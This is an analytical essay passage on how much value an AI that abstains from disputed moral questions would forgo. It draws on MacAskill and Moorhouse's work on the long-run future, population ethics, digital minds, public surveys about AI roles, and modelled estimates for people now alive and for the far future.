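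In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) expects that if humanity survives, it will achieve only 5% to 10% of what it could. If the chance of surviving this century is 80% and the future would then be worth 10% of the best possible one, removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Hardly anyone wants extinction, so a value-conservative AI could work on preventing it, but much of the 72% depends on disputed value questions. Nobody knows how much of the 72% anyone could secure by trying, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his approach.

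### What it could still get wrong

Most past societies thought it normal to do terrible things, such as keeping slaves, subjugating women and torturing prisoners. Sometimes even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. Today people raise tens of billions of farm animals a year in miserable conditions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Others think the great wrong of our age is something else, such as the more than 70 million abortions a year or the loss of species. They disagree about what matters most, but it would be surprising if the next society were the first without a serious moral blind spot.

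A common-sense utopia might fall far short of the best possible future because it is too small. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. If every happy life adds the same value wherever it is lived, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Its members wouldn't feel that anything was missing, and the people who could have lived in other galaxies would never exist to object.

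Whether a small society is a loss depends on how we should compare populations of different sizes, which is the subject of *population ethics*. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion people with excellent lives, each scoring 100 for wellbeing, or a trillion people with lives barely worth living, each scoring 2. The table gives the value of each population in billions of points.

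| View | How it works | 10 billion people at 100 | A trillion people at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up everyone's wellbeing | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Critical-level | Count only wellbeing above a set level, here 5, and subtract any shortfall | 950 | −3,000 |
| Variable-value | Multiply average wellbeing by the number of people, but give extra people less weight (here none beyond 10 billion) | 1,000 | 20 |

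On the total view, the crowded world is twice as good as the other, a result that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the critical-level view, the crowded world is worse than extinction. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious, so more thought may not produce an answer that everyone likes. Even if an AI declines to choose between these views, people's decisions about having children will still affect how large the population becomes.

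They may also create *digital minds*, computer programs that have experiences of their own. If such minds are possible, they could vastly outnumber humans. Shutting one down might be a kind of death. People might own them like any other software, which might be wrong even if the minds enjoyed their work. But if they had full voting rights, they could soon outvote humans on everything, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values have special importance. Past societies often recognised an injustice because its victims organised and protested, but as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, designers could build digital minds that never complain.

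Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Some think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, others that people should get what they want, and others that knowledge, friendship and beauty are good in themselves. Today they would all recommend better health and more money for the poor. But a civilisation that could design minds might fill the galaxies with machines in a constant state of bliss, which someone who cares only about pleasure would consider close to perfect and someone who values friendship almost worthless.

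Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible mistakes. A society might let whoever arrives first claim the galaxies, or divide them equally among people who have no use for them. It might allow too much suffering for the sake of freedom, or ban something very valuable, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. Its people might all live nearly identical happy lives when variety matters, or use up resources too soon because they undervalue the future. Stranger mistakes include mishandling infinite amounts of value and not taking seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. Often there is no safe option that most reasonable moral views would rate highly. Some environmentalists, for example, would want to leave most of space as a permanent nature reserve, while others would see an empty galaxy as a terrible waste.

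### Multiplying the factors

A single mistake could ruin an otherwise wonderful future if its value is a product:

value = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × … × fₙ

Each factor, such as happiness, freedom or variety, scores between 0 and 1, and the scores are multiplied together. If ten factors each score 0.8, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. All ten would have to reach about 0.93 for the future to count as mostly great, and a single factor at 0.1 would keep the product at or below 0.1 however well the others scored. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the effect of one low score to a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression. In another version of the model, they draw five scores at random between 0 and 1, and the average product is about 0.03.

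Much of this follows from multiplying the ten factors. Averaging them would give the same future a score of 0.8. Multiplying makes sense for size and happiness, since a vast population that feels nothing may be worth nothing, but it makes less sense for variety or equality. A happy society whose members were too alike would lack something, but few people would call it almost worthless.

Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-run future, raised a different problem in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the 2025 summary of the essay. He argued that if value is this fragile, fixing one factor does little good because the others will still be wrong. In the example with ten factors, perfecting one would raise the total only from 0.11 to 0.13. Shulman concluded that far more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better knowledge and better bargaining tend to get all the factors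 right together. In those worlds, the priority is to prevent a catastrophic disruption such as a permanent dictatorship, and a value-conservative AI could help with that.

MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. Shulman would be right if there were a hundred, but might not be if there were five. Moorhouse added that making the factors rise and fall together can help a great deal, even if none of them improves on average. For example, ten factors might each have a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of being worthless. The chance that all ten are perfect is about 0.1% if they are independent, but 50% if they all depend on one thing, such as how honestly a society debates.

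### Why most moral views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill try to show that almost everyone, not only utilitarians, should worry about unused galaxies. They do this by asking which moral views are *easygoing*, meaning that many different futures count as nearly the best, and which are *fussy*, meaning that few do.

On a *linear* view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. A mostly great future must use most of the reachable galaxies extremely well, because the best use of a galaxy may be far better than a merely pleasant one. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he meant it literally, but they suspect that other kinds of mind could have much better experiences than any human has had.

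On a *bounded* view, value approaches a ceiling, so a modest society might come close to it. Whether it does depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is full of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost straight, so in practice this view behaves like a linear one.

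The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. One way to do this is to count good and bad things separately, for example with

value = g / (g + 1) − b / (b + 1)

where *g* and *b* are the numbers of stars whose planets people use well and badly. A single good star, roughly common-sense utopia, scores 0.5. A civilisation that used all 10²² reachable stars well would score almost 1. But if just one of those stars were bad, the score would drop to slightly below 0.5. A future would have to be almost entirely free of bad things to count as mostly great.

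Another option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This view really is easygoing, but it has odd consequences. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happy galaxies, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, even a small risk of a terrible future may outweigh a large chance of a good one, and the view may favour extinction.

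In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader, OscarD, suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a number that rises with population, but by less and less. One more happy solar system would then hardly change the value of a huge balanced future. MacAskill agreed that this solves that problem. He said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the basic idea, and that this version would probably still imply that near-term extinction is good.

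Fussy views have odd consequences too, so this survey is weaker evidence against easygoing views than it first appears. Few moral views would remain if strange implications were enough to rule one out. On a linear view, for example, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a certainty of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical.

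### Reasons to settle for less

On one view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call *easygoing liberalism*, a future is good enough if everyone can live as they wish. They reply that people can be content with a future that has lost most of its value, especially if they can engineer their own preferences or their children's. A liberal can answer that freely chosen contentment is what matters. But digital minds are a problem even for liberals, who have to decide which beings are entitled to live as they wish. If a digital servant is entitled to this, a society that designed it to want only to serve has arguably failed by liberal standards.

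Other critics could reject the scale used to measure value. The gamble test assumes that any two futures can be compared and that people should judge gambles by their average value. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views don't allow this, and leave those views aside. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* discusses theories on which a cautious person may reasonably turn down a 50% chance of 100 units for a safer option with lower expected value. On such theories, someone who prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a coin toss may just dislike risk, in which case the preference doesn't show that common-sense utopia has more than half the value of the best future. So this objection weakens the main intuition in favour of an easy utopia as well as the case against it.

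The product model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, since none of its factors can fall below zero. If people spread factory farming to other planets or created vast numbers of suffering digital minds, a larger civilisation would be worse. MacAskill says he takes this risk seriously, although the series is mostly about improving good futures. He gives suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness, and expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberately created harms. Someone who gives suffering much more weight would care more about preventing cruelty and less about filling galaxies. An AI could probably prevent some cruelty without dispute, since few people defend it for its own sake, but the AI would first have to know which digital minds can suffer.

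The loss shrinks most under the person-affecting view, which holds that an empty galaxy deprives nobody of anything. On that view, a common-sense utopia would deliver nearly all of the value if it began soon enough for people now alive to enjoy it and the extra healthy years from slower ageing.

MacAskill advises people to allow for uncertainty between moral views instead of relying on one. An example in the essay gives equal weight to three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on a linear view. The average is 0.53, so it would only just count as mostly great.

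However, averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have made the linear view count for less than a billionth as much in ordinary decisions, merely because more had turned out to be possible.

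Three ways of weighing the moral views rank two invented plans differently. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the cautious plan, another method rates the two about equally, and a third strongly favours the ambitious plan. So people who agree on how likely each moral view is to be right could still disagree about whether a value-conservative AI would forgo most of the value or hardly any.

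### Trading instead of agreeing

People with very different ideals can agree on a great deal at first. They might cure the easily treated diseases and then end extreme poverty. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that these people will eventually face a choice in which achieving the best future on one view rules out the best future on another. Better arguments and AI advisers may not resolve the disagreement. Small differences may become large, just as two people who leave the same spot in different directions are close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even if there is a correct answer about which future is best, it may be so strange that people don't want to act on it.

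They could instead make a *moral trade*, in which each side gives up something it cares about less in return for something it cares about more. Bob, who hates litter, might start recycling if Annie, who cares about recycling, stops dropping litter. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians use the other galaxies to create as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get almost everything they want, and the utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

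Such trades work best between people who want different things. Someone who cares about nearby places can trade with someone who doesn't mind where happiness occurs, and someone who wants benefits soon can trade with someone who can wait. One plan may also serve two groups' goals, for instance by creating minds that are both blissful and wise. Trade works badly if both sides want every galaxy for incompatible purposes. For example, two religions that each want the universe to worship a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

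Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. If people spent 1% of all resources carrying out such threats, and harms and benefits weighed equally, the future would lose about two percentage points of its value. If harms weighed a hundred times as much, it would be worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent threats and still be acceptable to everyone.

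A value-conservative AI could find trades that people had overlooked and help enforce them without endorsing either side's ideals. It couldn't decide what each side owns at the start, which largely determines what each side gets. If a few people held all the power, most moral views would have no one with the power to bargain for them. Digital minds that don't exist yet can't bargain, so they would depend on someone else caring about them.

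### Near and distant space

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a similar division but gives AI a much larger role. Humans would keep control of the solar system and a large share of other resources. AIs that had proved trustworthy and good at philosophy would use the rest of space for whatever they concluded was best. If they decided that no use was objectively best, they would look for a compromise, acting like a parliament in which each moral view had seats in proportion to the number of people who would hold it after careful thought.

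Most people could probably accept such a deal, because they have no plans for distant galaxies. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that many would be horrified if the AIs concluded that the best use of space was an immense number of lives barely worth living, however far away those lives were. People who want space left untouched would object to settling it at all.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of an ideal world, and that a world nobody deliberately steered would achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value. An AI that abstained might leave humanity with the unsteered world, at under 1% of the ideal. These figures are guesses, and they count value impersonally. A value-conservative AI could not carry out the plan for distant space by itself, because the rule forbids it from acting on its own answers to disputed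 moral questions. It could help people negotiate the boundary and then leave the distant galaxies alone until people decided what to do with them.

### Value delayed and value lost for good

Leaving the galaxies alone would sacrifice very little. The expansion of the universe carries some of them out of reach every year, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion, or roughly four galaxies out of 20 billion. A century of debate would therefore lose about one fifty-millionth of the total. Even a tiny improvement in the final decision would make up for that on an impersonal view, and the delay would do almost no harm on the person-affecting view, because people alive today don't need other galaxies.

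Not every decision can wait so cheaply.

| Decision put off | What people can still gain later | What is lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| How to use distant galaxies | Nearly all the value, if nobody claims them first | About one part in five billion each year |
| How to treat digital minds | Good lives for minds created later | The wellbeing of any that people mistreat in the meantime |
| Whether to slow ageing | Longer lives for those still alive | The extra years of everyone who dies waiting |

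This suggests delaying decisions about space without delaying medicine. MacAskill similarly thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to any particular vision of the future. He wants society to aim first for *viatopia*, his term for a condition in which the risk of extinction is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures are still possible, and people make major decisions carefully. From there, society could reach a near-best future, whatever that turned out to be. Much of this is compatible with a value-conservative AI, which could work to keep humanity alive and let people choose which future to aim for.

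But if an AI abstains to keep an option open, the option stays open only if nobody else closes it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that rapid industrial growth driven by AI could make it possible to settle other star systems within years or decades. The first settlers might claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever have, and later generations might be unable to dislodge them. Suppose there were a 1% chance that, during a century of waiting, somebody seized the galaxies and achieved only a tenth of the value that a patient decision would have. The expected loss would be 0.9% of the total value, about 450,000 times the loss from the expansion of the universe over that century.

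People's values could also change for the worse while they wait. Bentham's Bulldog argues that without deliberate effort, the values that last will be those that spread most efficiently, and that these may be neither humane nor correct. Locking in today's values would prevent that, but it would also preserve today's mistakes, as would have happened if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on every later society.

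Waiting may also make a bargain harder to reach. Nobody now knows what they would want after long reflection, and most people would be satisfied with a tiny share of the universe's wealth. Once they are immensely rich and have settled on a cause that can use any number of galaxies, they will have less reason to give any up. This is a reason to agree early on how to share space, while leaving open what each group does with its share. The agreement could also be temporary. For example, governments could ban claims on other star systems for the next fifty years and then review the ban, though it would work only if they could stop every country and company able to launch a probe.

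## What the cases have in common and how much would be forgone

In most of the cases, people want the same result but disagree about how to get it, who receives it or what it does to society. Distant galaxies are an exception, because there people disagree about the aim itself. In the table, "serious" means that a sizeable minority of informed people object because of their values, and "some" means that the objections are fewer, more local or mostly about facts.

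| Case | Aim | Method | Allocation | Wider effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending infectious disease | Little | Serious: gene drives, compulsory vaccination | Some: scarce vaccine | Some: foreign influence |
| Distributing new treatments | Little | Little | Serious: whom to treat first | Little |
| Treating inborn deafness | Serious | Serious: deciding for infants | Little | Serious: fewer people who sign |
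| Slowing ageing | Little for preventing disease, serious for much longer lives | Little | Serious: the rich may get it first | Serious: entrenched power |
| Selecting and editing embryos | Little for disease, serious for other traits | Serious: discarding or altering embryos | Some: price | Serious: pressure on other parents |
| Scientific discovery | Little | Little | Some: credit | Serious for a few findings, such as attacks on encryption |
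| Golden Rice | Little | Serious: genetic modification | Little | Serious: control of seed |
| Automating work | Little | Little | Serious: who owns the machines | Serious: lost jobs and bargaining power |
| The long-run future | Serious | Serious: whether AIs should choose | Serious: who gets the galaxies | Serious: the treatment of digital minds |

People share the aim in five of the nine cases and dispute it in two, deafness and the long-run future. In the other two, ageing and embryos, they share the aim of preventing disease but disagree about going further. The narrow abstention rule would therefore let an AI work on most of the cases in the table. The broad rule, taken literally, would exclude all of them, because each involves at least one serious dispute.

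Most of these cases are well known because people fought over them, so they can't show how often benefits are contested in general. Uncontested benefits, such as better hurricane forecasts, don't produce court rulings. But the table does support the sceptics in one respect, because wider effects, the most common source of serious dispute (seven rows), tend to grow with the benefit. A drug that added fifty years to life would force changes to pension systems that one adding six months would not.

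### Relief of suffering and changes to human nature

Disagreement seems to start later when the purpose is to relieve suffering. Nobody defends malaria, sickle cell disease or blindness from lack of vitamin A, but people disagree about whether living to 150 or having a cleverer baby is a good goal at all. The best test is to keep the method the same and change only the purpose. Pew did this when it asked Americans about editing embryos, and it found far more support for treating disease than for raising intelligence.

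Two cases don't fit this pattern. Doctors offer gene therapy for deafness as relief, but the National Association of the Deaf rejects that aim. Vaccination changes healthy bodies, but hardly anyone objects to it for that reason.

A better predictor of dispute is whether the people affected regard what the treatment removes as a harm. People who have had measles regard it as one, but many Deaf adults don't see deafness that way. It is still unclear whom to ask, because a baby has no opinion and adults often grow attached to the life they have. This predictor also covers only disputes over a project's aim. Disputes over method depend more on whether people can opt out, which is why bed nets are much less disputed than gene drives.

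### Why people agree where they do

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things a rational person wants whatever else they want. Rights, opportunities, income and wealth are social primary goods. Health and intelligence are natural ones, which society can influence but can't hand out directly. The shared desire for primary goods explains much of the agreement over aims. A nun and a professional gambler want very different lives, but losing their sight or catching malaria would hinder both.

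The explanation covers only what people want for themselves. Because everybody wants protection from HIV, Kenya and Eswatini had to decide who would get lenacapavir first. Intelligence is also on Rawls's list of primary goods, yet most Americans oppose editing embryos to increase it. Primary goods are useful to people who already exist and have plans, so they don't help settle how many people there should be.

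Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, points out that Rawls assumes citizens have needs and capacities "within the normal range", and so sets disability aside. The economist Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, since two people with the same income may have very different abilities to use it. This approach takes account of disabilities such as deafness, but somebody must then decide which abilities matter. A deaf child who signs fluently among other signers lacks something important if hearing is one of them, but may lack nothing if the ability that matters is communicating.

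The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers another explanation, which doesn't require people to want the same things. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) describes *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people accept a particular result for different reasons. People can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they value the species for their own sake, want to keep ecosystems stable, or think an obscure plant may contain a useful drug. When the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission couldn't agree on whether punishment should be proportionate to the crime or deter future crimes, they left the question unsettled and based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

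The smallpox campaign was an agreement of this sort, since the Soviet Union and the United States each had its own reasons for joining it. Such agreements also make losing easier to accept. Sunstein says that people who lose a court case on narrow grounds "lose a decision, but not the world". An AI could act on many of these agreements without adopting any moral theory.

But agreement to "cure disease" is of a different kind, in which people accept a general principle and disagree about what it covers. Sunstein's example is that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal ideas, warns that agreements like this can conceal widespread disagreement about particular cases. Whoever applies the principle then makes many of the real decisions, as regulators do when a law requires them only to be "reasonable". An AI instructed to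 cure disease would be in the same position. To avoid making those decisions itself, it would have to look for agreement on each condition separately, such as malaria or OTOF deafness. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, says people get past such disputes in the same way, by turning to something more particular when they disagree on an abstraction.

People can agree and still be wrong, as Sunstein accepts. Average past criminal sentences may reflect a good deal of past prejudice, as psychiatry's old list of disorders did.

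A capable AI could also undo the agreements it relies on. For example, some people might support a law protecting rare plants because the plants may contain undiscovered medicines, while others support it because they value the plants for themselves. If an AI learned to design any drug from scratch, the first group would lose its reason to support the law while the second would still want it, so the law would become contested even though nobody's values had changed.

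### Where people want AI used

A survey of Americans shows a similar preference for help with shared aims over help with personal convictions. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults what part AI should play in various tasks. Of these, 74% wanted it to play some part in forecasting the weather, 70% in detecting financial crime and 66% in searching for new drugs. But 73% wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love. In the same survey, 60% opposed giving AI a role in deciding how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025).

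The AI company Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans to choose their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer came first, with 48%, and helping people with disabilities came second, with 36%. Therapy and relief from loneliness were near the bottom. The disability answer is ambiguous, since captions and gene therapy would both count as help.

Surveys from 2026 suggest that people care as much about who makes the decision as about the subject:

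- Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 78% would let AI translate for patients, including 26% who would let it do so without human review. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% want no AI at all and 5% would let it decide alone.
- Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would give AI the last word on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier operation. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% want AI kept out of it altogether. About a third would let it assist with hiring.
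- In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 73% say that publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how to vote, and 59% say the same of definitive diagnoses or treatment plans.

None of these questions distinguishes disliking the result from distrusting AI. Nearly everyone wants people with depression to get help, yet only 46% of respondents in the 2025 Pew survey wanted AI to play even a small role in mental health support. More of them, 61%, accepted AI for identifying criminal suspects, though that use raises many moral questions.

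Some of the distrust is about facts and can change. Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, describes a poll in which trust in AI rose from 41% to 55% after people read about real uses, such as spotting pancreatic cancer early. All 65 examples were positive, so the poll can't show what people would think after hearing both sides. Public opinion of AI has generally become less favorable. A poll by SSRS (2026) found 42% of respondents open to AI in their own health care, down from 52% in 2024, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year.

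The answers also create a difficulty for the broad rule. If 66% want AI to have some role in developing medicines, a sizeable minority, up to a third, may want it to have none. An AI that counted its own involvement as a contested method would then have to stop looking for a malaria vaccine. Designers would need to exclude that objection from the rule, even though some people object because of their values.

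### Supplying an option and deciding its use

For most cases in the table, optimists reply that the AI should supply knowledge and options, and people should decide what to do with them. An AI could have found the gene edit behind Casgevy without ranking patients, and could study cholesterol genes without ranking embryos. This division fits the surveys, in which many people accept AI as an assistant but very few accept it as a judge. Different places can also decide differently, so one country can release gene-drive mosquitoes while another relies on nets, though this works only until the mosquitoes cross the border. Most importantly for the optimists, many benefits that would otherwise be lost permanently would only be delayed.

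In a society, an extra option can harm even people who ignore it, though it is hard to see how it could harm somebody living alone. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982) that once people can choose, others can hold them responsible for what they didn't choose. Parents of a child with an inherited disease used to get only sympathy, and now somebody may ask why they didn't take the test. David Velleman made a similar argument about euthanasia in "Against the Right to Die" (1992). A patient who has been offered death can no longer stay alive by default, and may feel obliged to justify staying alive.

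One way to judge the reply is to ask whether people who refuse an option end up worse off than before it existed.

| Option | What happens to someone who refuses it |
|---|---|
| Gene therapy for sickle cell disease | Stays much as they were |
| Measles vaccine | Is safer, because fewer neighbours have measles |
| Hearing for deaf infants | A Deaf family has fewer people to sign with |
| Choosing embryos by IQ score | The child faces stronger competition |
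| Automated work | May lose a job to a machine they never chose to use |

The reply works well for the treatments in the top two rows, and probably for most of medicine, but badly for the other three rows. Even so, harm to people who refuse can't be enough to make an AI abstain, because nearly every successful invention harms somebody. Printing put scribes out of work, and few people think Gutenberg should have stopped. An AI would need some way to tell which losses matter, and people disagree about that too. It could at least forecast what would happen to those who refuse, and give the forecast to a government before releasing anything.

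"People decide" also leaves open which people should decide. In Burkina Faso, the villages at the field sites agreed to Target Malaria's work, but the national government ended it.

A second objection is that people can accept every step towards something they would have rejected as a whole. This may happen with drugs that each slow ageing a little. If each drug added as many years as metformin might, about 24 of them would raise the average lifespan from 80 years to 150.

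This objection assumes that today's opinion about the total should count for more than later opinions about each step, which isn't obvious. People who have watched their parents enjoy life at 100 know something that respondents to a 2013 telephone survey didn't. For Sunstein, one merit of agreeing case by case is that views can change as new facts come in, so disagreement sometimes turns into consensus.

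Whether people can still object and go back after each step matters more. Someone who turns against life extension at 110 can stop taking the drugs. But if a town regrets automating its factories, its workers may have already lost the power to bargain. Once most deaf children can hear, there may be too few signers left to argue for a signing school. In cases like these last two, an AI should ask for a decision about the total change early, while the people who stand to lose still have some influence.

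### An estimate for people now alive

The estimate below adopts the person-affecting view and measures benefits in years of life at today's standard of living, with each later year counting for 3% less than the one before. It takes the lifespans from Bostrom's scenarios and makes these assumptions:

1. Medicine that leaves ageing alone raises the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, which is worth 3.2 discounted years.
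2. Rejuvenation adds another 11.1 discounted years.
3. Cheap goods make each year 20% better, which is worth 4.3 years over a life without rejuvenation. In Jones's model, fast growth is worth about 5% to an average American, while doubled consumption is worth about two thirds to somebody who lives on a quarter as much.
4. The narrow rule loses 2% of the benefit of ordinary medicine, the share of the world's ill health due to hearing loss, autism and ADHD. The broad rule loses 10%, because it also rules out gene drives and other contested methods. The extra 8% is the top of the range for gene drives.
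5. Under both rules the AI may develop treatments and automate work, while governments decide who gets what.

An AI without any rule would then give the average person the equivalent of nearly 19 more years. The share forgone depends on the rule and on whether the AI may slow ageing.

| | AI may slow ageing | AI may not slow ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | less than 1% | 60% |
| Broad rule | 2% | 61% |

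The broad rule normally forbids drugs that slow ageing, which the narrow rule normally permits, so the share of benefit forgone is usually 61% under the broad rule and less than 1% under the narrow one. Their other differences account for only one or two percentage points of that gap.

Rejuvenation supplies so much of the total because, in Bostrom's figures, it accounts for 98.5% of the added years, or 77% after discounting. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows what the broad rule would then forgo.

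| Change | Share forgone |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Later years count in full | 98% |
| The AI may not automate work either | 84% |
| Cheap goods make each year 5% better | 74% |
| Cheap goods make each year two thirds better | 40% |
| Only 38% of people take the treatment, the share who told Pew they would want it | 39% |
| Without rejuvenation, everyone lives exactly 40 or 60 more years | 35% |
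| Governments permit slower ageing after ten years | 24% |
| Slower ageing adds 10 years instead of 1,340 | 17% |
| The AI may slow ageing from the start | 2% |

The answer depends most on whether treating ageing is permitted, and next on how well the treatments would work, which nobody knows. Abstaining for a time would also reduce the benefit, not only delay it. In the model's row for a ten-year wait, people lose more than a third of the value of rejuvenation, partly because some die before they can be treated and partly because the model gives later years less weight.

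The estimate leaves out better health during the years people would have had anyway, which could be the larger part of the benefit if medicine slows ageing only modestly. *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* (2025) estimates what a person would pay for slower ageing. In its most favourable scenario, the better health is worth over 5.5 million Swiss francs and the improved survival over 1.2 million. People would therefore forgo much less if AI could deliver the better health without the extra years, though Gems doubts that anyone can separate the two.

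### An estimate for the long-run future

On the impersonal view, the gains to people now alive are tiny beside those to everyone who might ever live. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, the share forgone is

(v − c) / (v − n)

Here v is the expected value of the future with an unrestricted AI, c with a value-conservative AI, and n with neither. In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, achieves a tenth of what it could, so n is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

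Suppose the narrow rule lets the AI remove every threat to survival. The broad rule lets it remove only half the risk, because some methods, such as watching every laboratory in the world, are contested. An unrestricted AI removes all the risk and, except in the second row, achieves the best feasible future.

| What happens after the AI abstains | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| The future stays at a tenth of the best | 98% | 99% |
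| The same, but an unrestricted AI would have reached only a fifth of the best | 83% | 92% |
| The AI helps to bring about common-sense utopia, worth 0.8 | 22% | 30% |
| After a century, people choose as well as the unrestricted AI would have | 1% | 12% |

The last row includes a 1% chance that somebody seizes the galaxies during the century of waiting and wastes nine tenths of their value. The 0.8 score for common-sense utopia comes from the more easygoing moral views, and it could be far lower if the value of the future is a product of many factors. All four rows assume that the unrestricted AI would act on good values. If it acted confidently on bad ones, people would lose nothing by having an AI that abstained, and might avoid a catastrophe.

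Here the choice of rule matters less than what people do afterwards. Under the narrow rule, the share forgone falls from 98% to 1% if people eventually answer the disputed questions well themselves. They could succeed even if very few possible futures are close to the best. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. People who want to find the best future have a similar advantage over chance. But engineers could see when a design failed, while a society that had settled for a tenth of the possible value might never notice.

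A low score also wouldn't have to mean a bleak future. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow. Our own world without any pain might be worth about that much.
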